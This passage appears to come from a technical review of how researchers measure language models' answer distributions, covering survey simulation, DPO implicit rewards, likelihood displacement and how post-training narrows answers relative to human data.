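These corrections also apply to option letters. For four options, rotating the list four times puts each option in every position once. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the corrections matter by reversing the options and adding or removing their letters. It compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models. For the largest models, agreement across these variations (kappa) was only 0.27 when answers were read from the first token. It rose to 0.74 when the software forced the model to write out one of the valid options, and to 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own response. Some of the gap may come from scoring only the most likely option, since a tiny change in probabilities can change the scored answer when two options are nearly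 equal. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey respondents.

Forced choice gives a win rate for each pair of answers, not a distribution over all of them. Converting the win rates into a distribution requires an additional rule, such as Borda scores or the Luce shares of fitted rewards, which brings its own assumptions and discards some information. The unconverted win rates are more useful for comparisons with labelers' choices.

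### Stated distributions

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model for its distribution directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave post-trained models a survey question with its options and asked for whole-number percentages that add up to 100. They call this estimation, and call collecting individual answers emulation. Estimation needs only one response, although they averaged several for models without post-training, whose output varied more. Because the percentages are whole numbers, any option below half a percent is rounded to zero.

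A model can state a distribution correctly and still not follow it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin had a 0.5% chance of heads and asked for one flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. Yet for five of six kinds of distribution, it correctly identified the kind and its parameters at least 90% of the time. Larger untrained models were no better at sampling from unfamiliar distributions.

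A stated distribution is therefore poor evidence of how often the model itself would give each answer. It measures what the model can report about a population. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models are generally better at describing a population this way than at emulating one.

### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, and different texts can lead to different answers. Its probability of an answer is therefore an average over all the reasoning texts it might write. Arzhantsev and colleagues express this as

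P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given reasoning)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts end with a 0.95 probability of "coffee", and the other 40% end with 0.10. The model then recommends coffee 61% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10). Reading the probability after a single reasoning text would give either 0.95 or 0.10, and neither is close.

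There are too many possible reasoning texts to list, so researchers sample them. They can average the answer's probability after each text or count the final answers, which works even if the provider returns no log-probabilities. In the example, 100 reasoning texts give a standard error of 0.042 with averaging and 0.049 with counting. Log-probabilities help little here because most of the variation comes from which reasoning text the model writes.

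Turning the reasoning off can't replace averaging, because the probability a model gives without thinking can differ from the averaged one. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. Stopping the reasoning partway can also change the result. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sampled continuations from several points along the same reasoning text. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 overtook it as the reasoning went on.

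### Temperature

Log-probabilities computed directly from the model's logits describe the distribution at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the software uses to generate text. Samples, including forced choices, reflect the distribution at the temperature used to generate them. Chawla and colleagues used each model's default temperature, so one model may look more decisive than another partly because its default temperature is lower.

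If each answer is a single token and the temperature T is known, a researcher can reverse the effect of temperature by raising each observed share to the power T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, for example, observed shares of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This fails for longer answers, because the software applies temperature to each token separately, and at T = 0, because the samples contain only one answer. For reasoning models without a temperature setting, samples show the distribution only under the provider's settings.

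Raising the temperature can make samples more varied, which is why Grief-Albert and colleagues used 1.5 for post-trained models. But the samples then no longer come from the model's T = 1 distribution, and if the model ranks the options in the wrong order by probability, raising the temperature doesn't correct the ranking. In the coin example, no temperature brings the probability of heads below one half.

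### Comparing two distributions

A researcher can use a distance to summarise the difference between the model's distribution and people's. Jo quotes a Pew Research Center survey question about how much priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. The table shows people's answers, rounded, next to those of two invented models and an even split.

| | Top priority | Important, not top | Lower priority | Should not be done | Total variation | Wasserstein |
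|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.04 | | |
| Model X | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Model Y | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For Model X, the differences are 0.26, −0.18, −0.05 and −0.03. Their absolute values add up to 0.52, so the distance is 0.26. This is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distributions identical.

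Wasserstein distance also counts how far probability has to move, with neighbouring options one step apart. Adding the differences from left to right and summing the absolute values of the running totals gives the distance. Model X's running totals are 0.26, 0.08 and 0.03, which add up to 0.37. Model Y has the same total variation distance, but 0.26 of its probability has to move three steps, from "should not be done" to "top priority", so its Wasserstein distance is 0.78. This fits the intuition that Model Y misrepresents people more. The measure assumes that all steps are equally large and that the options have a natural order. Total variation is the better choice for unordered options such as coffee, tea and water.

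Both distributions must add up to 1. Jo computed total variation from the raw probabilities of listed answers to open quiz questions. A small Llama model gave those answers almost no probability, yet its total variation distance from people's answers was only about 0.5, because the formula left out the probability of everything else the model might have written.

Sampling also inflates the distance. Even a model that matched people's answers to the Pew question exactly would have an average total variation distance of about 0.06 after 100 draws and 0.04 after 250. Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. This correction matters most when a question has many options or a study has few draws, because the noise can then be as large as the difference between two models.

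## How well real models' probabilities recover their training preferences

If training works as the theory assumes, ranking answers by implicit reward (β times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability) gives the same order as ranking them by fitted reward. Researchers can check this on pairs of answers that people have already compared, by counting how often the answer people chose has the higher implicit reward.

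### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the simplest version of this test ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other answer. Reward accuracy compares implicit rewards instead of probabilities. Guessing would score 50% on either measure.

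A model can have high ranking accuracy without any preference training. In the drinks example, majorities prefer coffee to tea, coffee to water and tea to water, and the reference model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 already put all three pairs in the right order. The implicit rewards of a perfectly trained model would get only two pairs right, because the fitted rewards put tea above coffee. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because software samples from the model's probabilities, not the ratio. Reward accuracy matters more for inferring preferences, because the ratio removes whatever the reference model already favoured.

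In 2024 tests on common preference datasets, open models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four models did so in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Length probably explains why they did worse than guessing, since people often prefer the longer answer and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Dividing the log-probabilities by length raised the figures to 53% or 54%.

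Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve, by multiplying the reference odds by the vote odds raised to the power 1/β. At the median of the β values they tried, this ideal accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points above the measured one. The ideal is probably too high. The formula gives infinite odds when all raters agree, so Chen and colleagues replaced 100% with a number just below it. That number still implies an enormous preference, much stronger than a few unanimous votes can support.

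The gap exists partly because DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time the model started to overfit. The difference in implicit reward grew on most of the wrongly ranked pairs, but not enough to reverse the reference model's ranking.

Suppose the reference model makes the preferred answer e^c times less likely than the rejected one. It follows from the loss that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its implicit rewards give at least a σ(βc) probability that people choose the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, that threshold is 73% for c = 10, which is the effect of about 20 extra tokens, and 99.3% for c = 50. If 80% of people prefer the answer, perfect training corrects the ranking at c = 10 but not at c = 50. A model that ranks a pair wrongly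 by probability may therefore still have learned the preference.

Training for longer corrected more rankings but eventually made the text worse. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 of the Pythia model's responses at different stages of training. Ranking accuracy and GPT-4's approval both rose at first, but then approval fell while accuracy kept rising.

### Implicit rewards on new answers

Newer measurements use the implicit reward, and the results are still modest. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, tested the 8-billion-parameter DPO version of Tülu 3. Its implicit reward picked the right answer in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for a leading explicit reward model, a separate network that outputs a score. In *AgenticGen* (2026), the preferred texts were plans and drafts for advertisements that had done better with the public.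 The implicit reward after DPO identified them 57.4% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the model's plain probabilities before DPO. Because both the model and the scoring rule changed, this comparison does not show how well the plain probabilities would have done after DPO.

The models in RMGAP also had different training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, removed that difference by training both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same comparisons and the same loss. These are the average accuracies:

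| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
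| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in an answer than explicit rewards do. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar representations, so a comparison that raises the score of "I'd have tea" tends to raise the score of "A cup of tea for me" as well. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and making one word more likely at some point in a text makes the alternatives there less likely, including its synonyms.

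In the simplest case, every answer is one token long and training changes only the network's output layer. The DPO loss for a pair then depends on the difference between two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. Training on "coffee" and "water" therefore changes only their logits. The new denominator affects "tea" and "chai" equally, so their implicit rewards stay equal, however strongly people prefer one of them. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% here, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its representations are good enough.

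The researchers also tested this on longer answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four agreeing responses, which they marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below chance. The implicit rewards ranked nearly every paraphrased pair backwards, so someone reading them would have concluded that the annotators preferred disagreement. This is an extreme case because there were only eight training responses, and rewording reduced accuracy far less on real chat data.

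Token-level cues do not explain why implicit reward models trained on chat did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

One experiment ruled out a popular explanation for why implicit reward models do worse, which is that they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Researchers trained a small model to tell whether a list of points was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was right on 99.3% of new pairs, yet the model never generated a valid cycle. So a log-ratio can reflect a preference that doesn't show up in samples. For example, if training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in 45 million, its log-ratio is 10, but the answer is still very unlikely to be sampled.

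### Preferred answers that become less likely

Training often makes the preferred answer less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and this margin can grow while both answers' probabilities fall.

Suppose people compare only tea and water, and everyone picks tea. Training might raise coffee's probability from 0.6 to 0.79 while lowering tea's from 0.3 to 0.20 and water's from 0.1 to 0.01. Tea has lost a third of its probability, but water has lost nine tenths, so tea's log-ratio is now 1.9 higher than water's and the loss has gone down. Someone reading the log-ratios would correctly conclude that people prefer tea to water, but would also conclude that they like coffee best, although nobody compared coffee with anything.

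Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and showed that it happens even when the training data is one prompt with one-token answers. They trained three models to prefer one word to another, such as "Yes" to "No", when asked whether they agreed with a statement. In every run, the preferred word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training. For Llama-3-8B, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the probability went largely to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the words that gained included "Yes".

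This happens because of how the network represents words. Each token has a vector in the output layer, and a training step pushes the model toward the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction cancels most of their shared negative meaning. The result may point more toward "Yes" than toward "No". The same happens with longer answers when their internal representations are too similar. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers from the training data prevented this drop.

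*DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same effect on ordinary datasets, where the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers in the test data was lower after DPO than before. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers with similar meaning. It suggests that the fall comes from interference among many pairs, where a step for one pair lowers the probability of similar answers in another. Interference can't fully explain the fall, since it also occurred in the experiments with only one prompt, though those ran for many steps and used very similar words.

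Some preferred answers should lose probability even in perfect training. In the drinks example, coffee loses probability although a majority prefers it to both other drinks. So if a model gives an answer less often after training, people may still have preferred it in every comparison.

### Reconstructing a reward from a model's activations

Another approach is to examine a trained model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained three very small models to write positive film reviews. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), so the researchers knew the true value of every word. They then recorded activations in the five layers that training had changed most, and used a simple regression,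 called a probe, to predict each word's reward from a compressed version of these activations.

The probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but they hardly recovered how the words ranked. Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was between 0.02 and 0.09. Only the highest value was statistically distinguishable from zero, and even that means only about 55% of pairs were in the right order. One model's probe rated "great" at 1.0 (true value 3.1) and "precious" at −0.8 (true value 2.7).

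These two results are hard to reconcile. If positive and negative words were about equally common, getting that many signs right would by itself produce a tau of about 0.3, because most positive words would rank above most negative ones. Perhaps most of the words had the same sign, or the two measures used different sets of words.

Marks and colleagues report much better results for an easier task. In models trained with DPO to be helpful and harmless, or to be toxic, their probes distinguished rewarded from unrewarded text at least 99.8% of the time. But toxic and polite texts differ in so many ways that a probe of the same model before training might do just as well. Without that control, the result does not show that the model learned the distinction from preference training. Comparing a model's outputs with its baseline's has worked better so far, as in the tests by Beigi and colleagues.

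### Probability and quality

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda et al., 2024) shows that when large collections of an aligned model's answers are compared, those with less probable text under the base model have a higher average reward, so a reader can't assume that the answers the base model considers likely are the good ones. At the training optimum, an answer's log-probability under the aligned model equals its log-probability under the base model (the reference model in training) plus reward/β, minus a constant. In a large collection of the aligned model's answers, the average log-probability under that model is close to a fixed value. The average log-probability under the base model and the average reward/β must then add up to a nearly fixed value too, so when one is lower, the other is higher.

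Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2 7B trained for helpfulness, with two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across individual answers, the reward rose with the probability under the original model (a rank correlation of 0.38). Across large collections of answers, average reward and average probability had a correlation of −0.93. This reversal between individual answers and groups is an example of Simpson's paradox. The −0.93 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the 50,000 collections were built by resampling the same few thousand answers for each combination. It mostly reflects differences between the 25 combinations, since higher temperatures gave less probable text and higher rewards.

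Log-ratios avoid this problem because they compare the two models, but a large log-ratio does not guarantee a good answer. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the implicit reward weights every token equally, although the first few tokens affect an answer's quality most. They cut off 1,000 pairs of chat answers at various points, had models complete them, and found that most of the difference in quality within pairs was already present early on. A long, routine ending can therefore add a lot to an answer's log-ratio without improving the answer.

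### Comparing two models word by word

A researcher can search the whole vocabulary for the words that training favoured, rather than scoring only given answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) asked models to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The raw probabilities of fine-tuned models put too much weight on common tokens such as "The" and "A", which usually begin a longer answer, so the paper studied reward models instead.

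Taking log-ratios removes that problem but exaggerates changes in very unlikely tokens. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio is 6.9, far above tea's 0.48, although both models would almost never produce it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. To test this weighted score, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to use ten words about authority more often. The score recovered those words better than any other measure they tried.

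The weighting is good at finding the changes that users would notice, but it can change the order of preference. For the drinks at β = 1, the weighted scores are 0.19 for tea, −0.07 for water and −0.12 for coffee. Water now ranks above coffee because it was rare, so its steep fall in probability gets little weight.

The same score can compare models that have no training history in common. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" on the Llama side. These scores don't measure any group of annotators' preferences, since neither model in a pair was trained from the other. In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in ten public reward models. Those built on Llama favoured words about achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference remained when they trained their own reward models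 on identical comparisons. Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward would therefore recover some of the base model's leanings along with people's preferences.

### Identifying the group behind the data

A harder test is whether a model's answers reveal whose preferences it learned. Researchers at Stanford used PRISM ratings of conversations on neutral topics by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. For each country, they trained a copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on about 600 pairs. They then compared the four models' answer probabilities on international survey questions with how people in each country had answered.

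The four models' answer probabilities showed no reliable sign of the country each was trained on. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the American and British models matched their own country about 0.02 better than they matched the other countries, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs 0.03 and 0.02 worse. All four margins of error included zero. Four identical models would produce the same pattern if they were all closest to American and British opinion, as these four were. They probably share that leaning with the original Qwen model.

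Writing style revealed little more. A classifier using 22 features, such as word counts and punctuation, distinguished the American model's texts from the British model's with 52.7% accuracy. Always guessing "American" would have scored 51.7%, because 150 of the 290 texts came from the American model.

The test was demanding because it used a tiny model and few comparisons, and the training topics didn't overlap with the survey. It gives some reason to doubt that neutral conversations pass on a country's political opinions, but it can't show what happens when annotators judge answers about politics directly. Comparing each model with the untrained Qwen model would be more sensitive, because it would cancel the leaning all four share.

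### Direction, size and order

The safest way to infer which of two answers training favored is to check which one gained probability relative to the other, when both resemble the training data and the reader has the right reference model. DPO works by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and in the Pythia run this usually happened even where the rejected answer still had the higher probability. Whether a single answer's probability rose or fell is much weaker evidence, because displacement can lower the preferred answer's probability too.

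The size of a preference is the hardest to recover, because recovering it also requires the value of β and a model trained close to the optimum. The probes used to recover graded rewards from activations mostly recovered the sign of the rewards, not their size.

An accuracy of 57% in ordering new answers is nearly useless for one pair, but it can be enough for a general question, such as whether annotators liked short answers. If a researcher scored 400 pairs that each contained a short and a long answer, and the errors were independent, the majority of the scores would give the correct answer more than 99% of the time. But errors that come from particular tokens are not independent, and the paraphrase experiment shows that they can reverse nearly every pair at once. Before trusting such a result, the researcher should check that the order stays the same when the answers are reworded in several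 ways.

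## How post-trained models' answers compare with the spread of human answers

In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that base models, which have had no post-training, matched the spread of people's survey answers more closely than post-trained models did. Newer studies mostly find the same when models give answers one at a time (emulation). When researchers instead ask models directly what percentage of people would give each answer (estimation), post-trained models usually do better.

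### Sampling opinions and stating them

Grief-Albert and colleagues used their 59 Pew questions to compare three open models before and after post-training. They ran every question once for each of seven groups: the general public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and people's answers.

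| | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

An even split over the four options would score 0.271. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stating distributions, scored 0.142.

The base models' samples were closer to people's answers than the post-trained models' samples in all 21 comparisons, but this doesn't make them good simulators, because they beat the even split in only 11. On Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20, so they tend to put probability near the right options without getting the shares right. The post-trained models' samples were further from people's answers than a guess that uses no information.

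The 7B Olmo model is the exception on stated distributions, mainly because of its results for very conservative people. Its post-trained version was much less accurate than its base version for that group (0.370 against 0.268), but more accurate for the general public (0.175 against 0.235).

Post-trained models' answers to a question were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as base models' answers were, measured by shared word pairs, even at a temperature of 1.5. Post-trained models made differences between groups about twice as large as in the survey, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. A model that always gives a group's most common answer would be expected to exaggerate differences. If 55% of one group and 45% of another choose the first of two options, such a model turns a gap of 10 points into one of 100.

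Part of the difference could come from the prompts. The base models continued an interview transcript, whereas the post-trained models followed an instruction to act as a survey participant. The survey also dates from 2019, and opinions have changed since.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap within a single post-trained model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote 100 short personas from six attributes, such as age, income and party, and collected one answer from each persona to each of 100 Pew questions. The pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real ones. Asking the model once for the whole distribution, with no personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. Copying the personas from people who had answered the survey did not help (0.48).

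Jang and colleagues also repeated some questions 50 times with the same persona, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. One person with a firm opinion would answer that consistently, but the model's answers should vary because a persona with only six attributes fits many people, who don't all agree. Shuffling the options and rewording the question from call to call reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

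In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human choices and opinions. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the post-trained ones usually did better, which seems to contradict the results above. However, they read token probabilities from the base models and asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so they compared each kind of model on the task that suits it. Even then, post-training helped only on questions where people largely agree, and hurt on questions that divide them. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-trained models following instructions better but producing distributions that are too narrow.

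### Survey respondents and annotators

Pew surveyed different people from the annotators whose comparisons trained these models, and it asked them a different kind of question. A mismatch between a model's answers and Pew's results therefore doesn't show that training lost the annotators' preferences.

It would not show this even if the two groups were the same people. In the drinks example at β = 0.1, the trained model answers "tea" 99.8% of the time, which puts its distribution 0.51 away from people's first choices, further than any average in the table above. Yet we can still recover the fitted rewards exactly from the log-ratios between the trained and reference models. Conversely, the base models came closest to the survey when sampled, even though they had never been trained on comparisons.

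To connect survey results with training preferences, researchers would need preference comparisons and survey answers from the same people. They could then train a model on the comparisons alone and measure whether its answers moved toward those people's survey answers. The Stanford experiment with four countries came close to this design, but its annotators and survey respondents shared only a nationality.

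### Choices in experiments and games

Opinion surveys are a narrow test of whether a model resembles people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues used transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters like "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to the response the person gave.

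Post-trained models predicted people's responses less well than their base models did in almost every comparison. The average effect size was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so these losses are slight. They were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning tasks, and a model trained to give correct answers may stop predicting those mistakes.

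The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen models:

| | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of instruction training (Cohen's d) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening gap comes from changes in post-training.

Overconfidence can explain only part of why post-trained models predict human responses less well. People are inconsistent, so a model that puts 99% on one response does badly whenever someone chooses another. Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most probable response was the one the person gave. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, this accuracy would stay the same, because the most probable response would not change. But the post-trained models were less accurate, so training must also have changed which response was most probable.

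This fits the formula for the trained distribution, in which a small β changes which answer is most likely when the reward and the reference model disagree, as they do for coffee and tea. But the accuracy test doesn't show how much of the loss comes from overconfidence. Fitting a temperature to each model before scoring it would give an estimate.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, negotiation and other multi-round games. The base model predicted better nearly ten times as often as the post-trained one. Post-trained models did better in one-shot textbook games, in choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Post-trained models therefore seem to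 predict people well when people act as theory recommends, but badly once players start to return favours or retaliate.

### Steering a model toward another view

A narrow default may be harmless if users can change it. For example, a model can recommend a meat dish by default as long as it switches when the user turns out to be vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes default collapse, in which a model keeps giving one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from steerability loss, in which it stops adopting other perspectives even when asked.

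Researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers expressing opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each end and tested both copies on new questions. The models were versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and the training methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

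With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on almost every new question early in the first pass through the data. At the start of training, most questions were steerable, meaning that the model gave the individualist answer when asked for individualism and the collectivist one when asked for collectivism. Later, the models chose the trained side whatever the instruction. In both DPO and reinforcement learning, steerability fell more when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weaker.

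Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still tell which answer the instruction called for but didn't give it, or could no longer tell. They showed a model both answers and asked which one expressed, for example, collectivism. Performance on this task fell along with steerability, and most of the questions that models failed on one test they also failed on the other.

The models may not have lost any understanding. A model that always picks the individualist answer would fail the recognition test whatever it understood. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. A small amount of training on recognition questions raised both of Llama's scores from near zero to over 90%, while its trained default mostly remained, so the ability was probably still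 there but harder to elicit.

The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many goals. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found a weaker version of the problem in released models from three families. Many of their tasks gave a model several of a person's earlier answers and asked it to predict the next one. On tasks like this, post-trained models were significantly less accurate than base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of ability with examples in the prompt, post-training helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2. So the models could still learn from examples, but had trouble using them to depart from their usual answers.

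### Training a model to match a distribution

Further training can widen the spread of a model's answers again. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small post-trained models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question agree, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. In the drinks example, two people's first choices agree 50% of the time. If a model answers "tea" 99.8% of the time, two of its answers agree 99.6% of the time, so its ratio is about 2. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and after fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four came close to 1.

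A ratio of 1 shows that the model's answers are as varied as people's, but the answers themselves may differ. A model that split evenly between tea and water would score about 1, although nobody's first choice is water. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in agreement is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's distribution to the model's, so a model whose distribution is close to people's must give answers about as varied as theirs.

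Arabi and colleagues train models to follow a distribution given in the prompt. They use GRPO, for which the obvious reward would be how well the whole group of sampled answers matches the target. But every answer in the group would then get the same reward, and nothing would remain after GRPO subtracts the average. They instead reward each answer by

2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

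Suppose the target is 51% coffee and 49% tea, and a group of 64 answers contains 4 coffees and 60 teas. For each coffee, 3 of the other 63 answers are coffee, so its reward is 2 × (0.51 − 0.048), or about 0.92. Each tea gets 2 × (0.49 − 0.937), or about −0.89. Training therefore makes coffee more likely. If all 64 answers were tea, they would all get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. A model that says "coffee" with probability 0.002 would produce an all-tea group 88% of the time, so a fully collapsed model would learn slowly at first.

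After about an hour of training on one GPU, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at following kinds of distribution it had not seen. Its median distance from the target, beyond what chance would produce, fell from 0.59 to 0.38, and its scores on general tests barely changed. Training the model directly on the target probabilities reduced the distance almost as much, to 0.41, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 51% to 28%.

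In a second experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns and on the answers people in different countries gave to opinion questions. The excess distance fell by 80% to 92% on new prompts of these two kinds, and by 61% to 72% on a task about different groups' book preferences, which was not part of the training. When prompts left out the percentages, so that the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the contents of the urn, the distance still fell by 56% to 69%. The training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 points. All the questions had at most six options. The developer also had to supply the right percentages during training, so the method cannot discover a population's preferences from comparisons.

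Dierking and colleagues combine a target with ordinary preference training. They add a second penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a chosen distribution over perspectives. (They write both weights as inverses.) If each answer expresses one perspective, the best share for each perspective is proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, with α = λ/(β + λ)

In the drinks example, with β = 0.1 and a target of 51% coffee and 49% tea, setting λ = 0.1 raises the probability of coffee from 0.2% to about 4%, and λ = 1 raises it to about 37%. Answers that express the same perspective keep the relative probabilities they had after ordinary training. Their practical version applies the penalty to the average over many prompts, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. In the two small experiments they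 have run so far, the model's views moved closer to the target while its reward for a different value rose.

### Why post-training narrows the answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor samples. One is that post-training turns a model that can write as many different people into one that writes as a single character, a helpful assistant. When a prompt asks for a Republican's opinion, the model would produce an assistant's imitation of a Republican. The assistant can still describe public opinion well, because that is a factual question. The other, simpler explanation is that post-training only lowers the entropy of the output.

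Lower entropy accounts for part of the problem. Jang and colleagues found on 20 questions that rewording the prompts and raising the temperature improved the match with people by similar amounts per unit of entropy added. But lower entropy can't explain why post-trained models' most probable responses were less accurate in the psychology experiments. Models are also sometimes much too uncertain. The Qwen model, for example, gave heads a probability of 67.8% when the prompt said 0.5%.

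The evidence for a single character is indirect. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people worse when the transcript appeared in the models' usual chat format, which may bring out the assistant character. Even without that format, they did worse than base models. A character also adds little to the explanation when there is nobody to imitate. For example, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of calls when the prompt ruled out 42.

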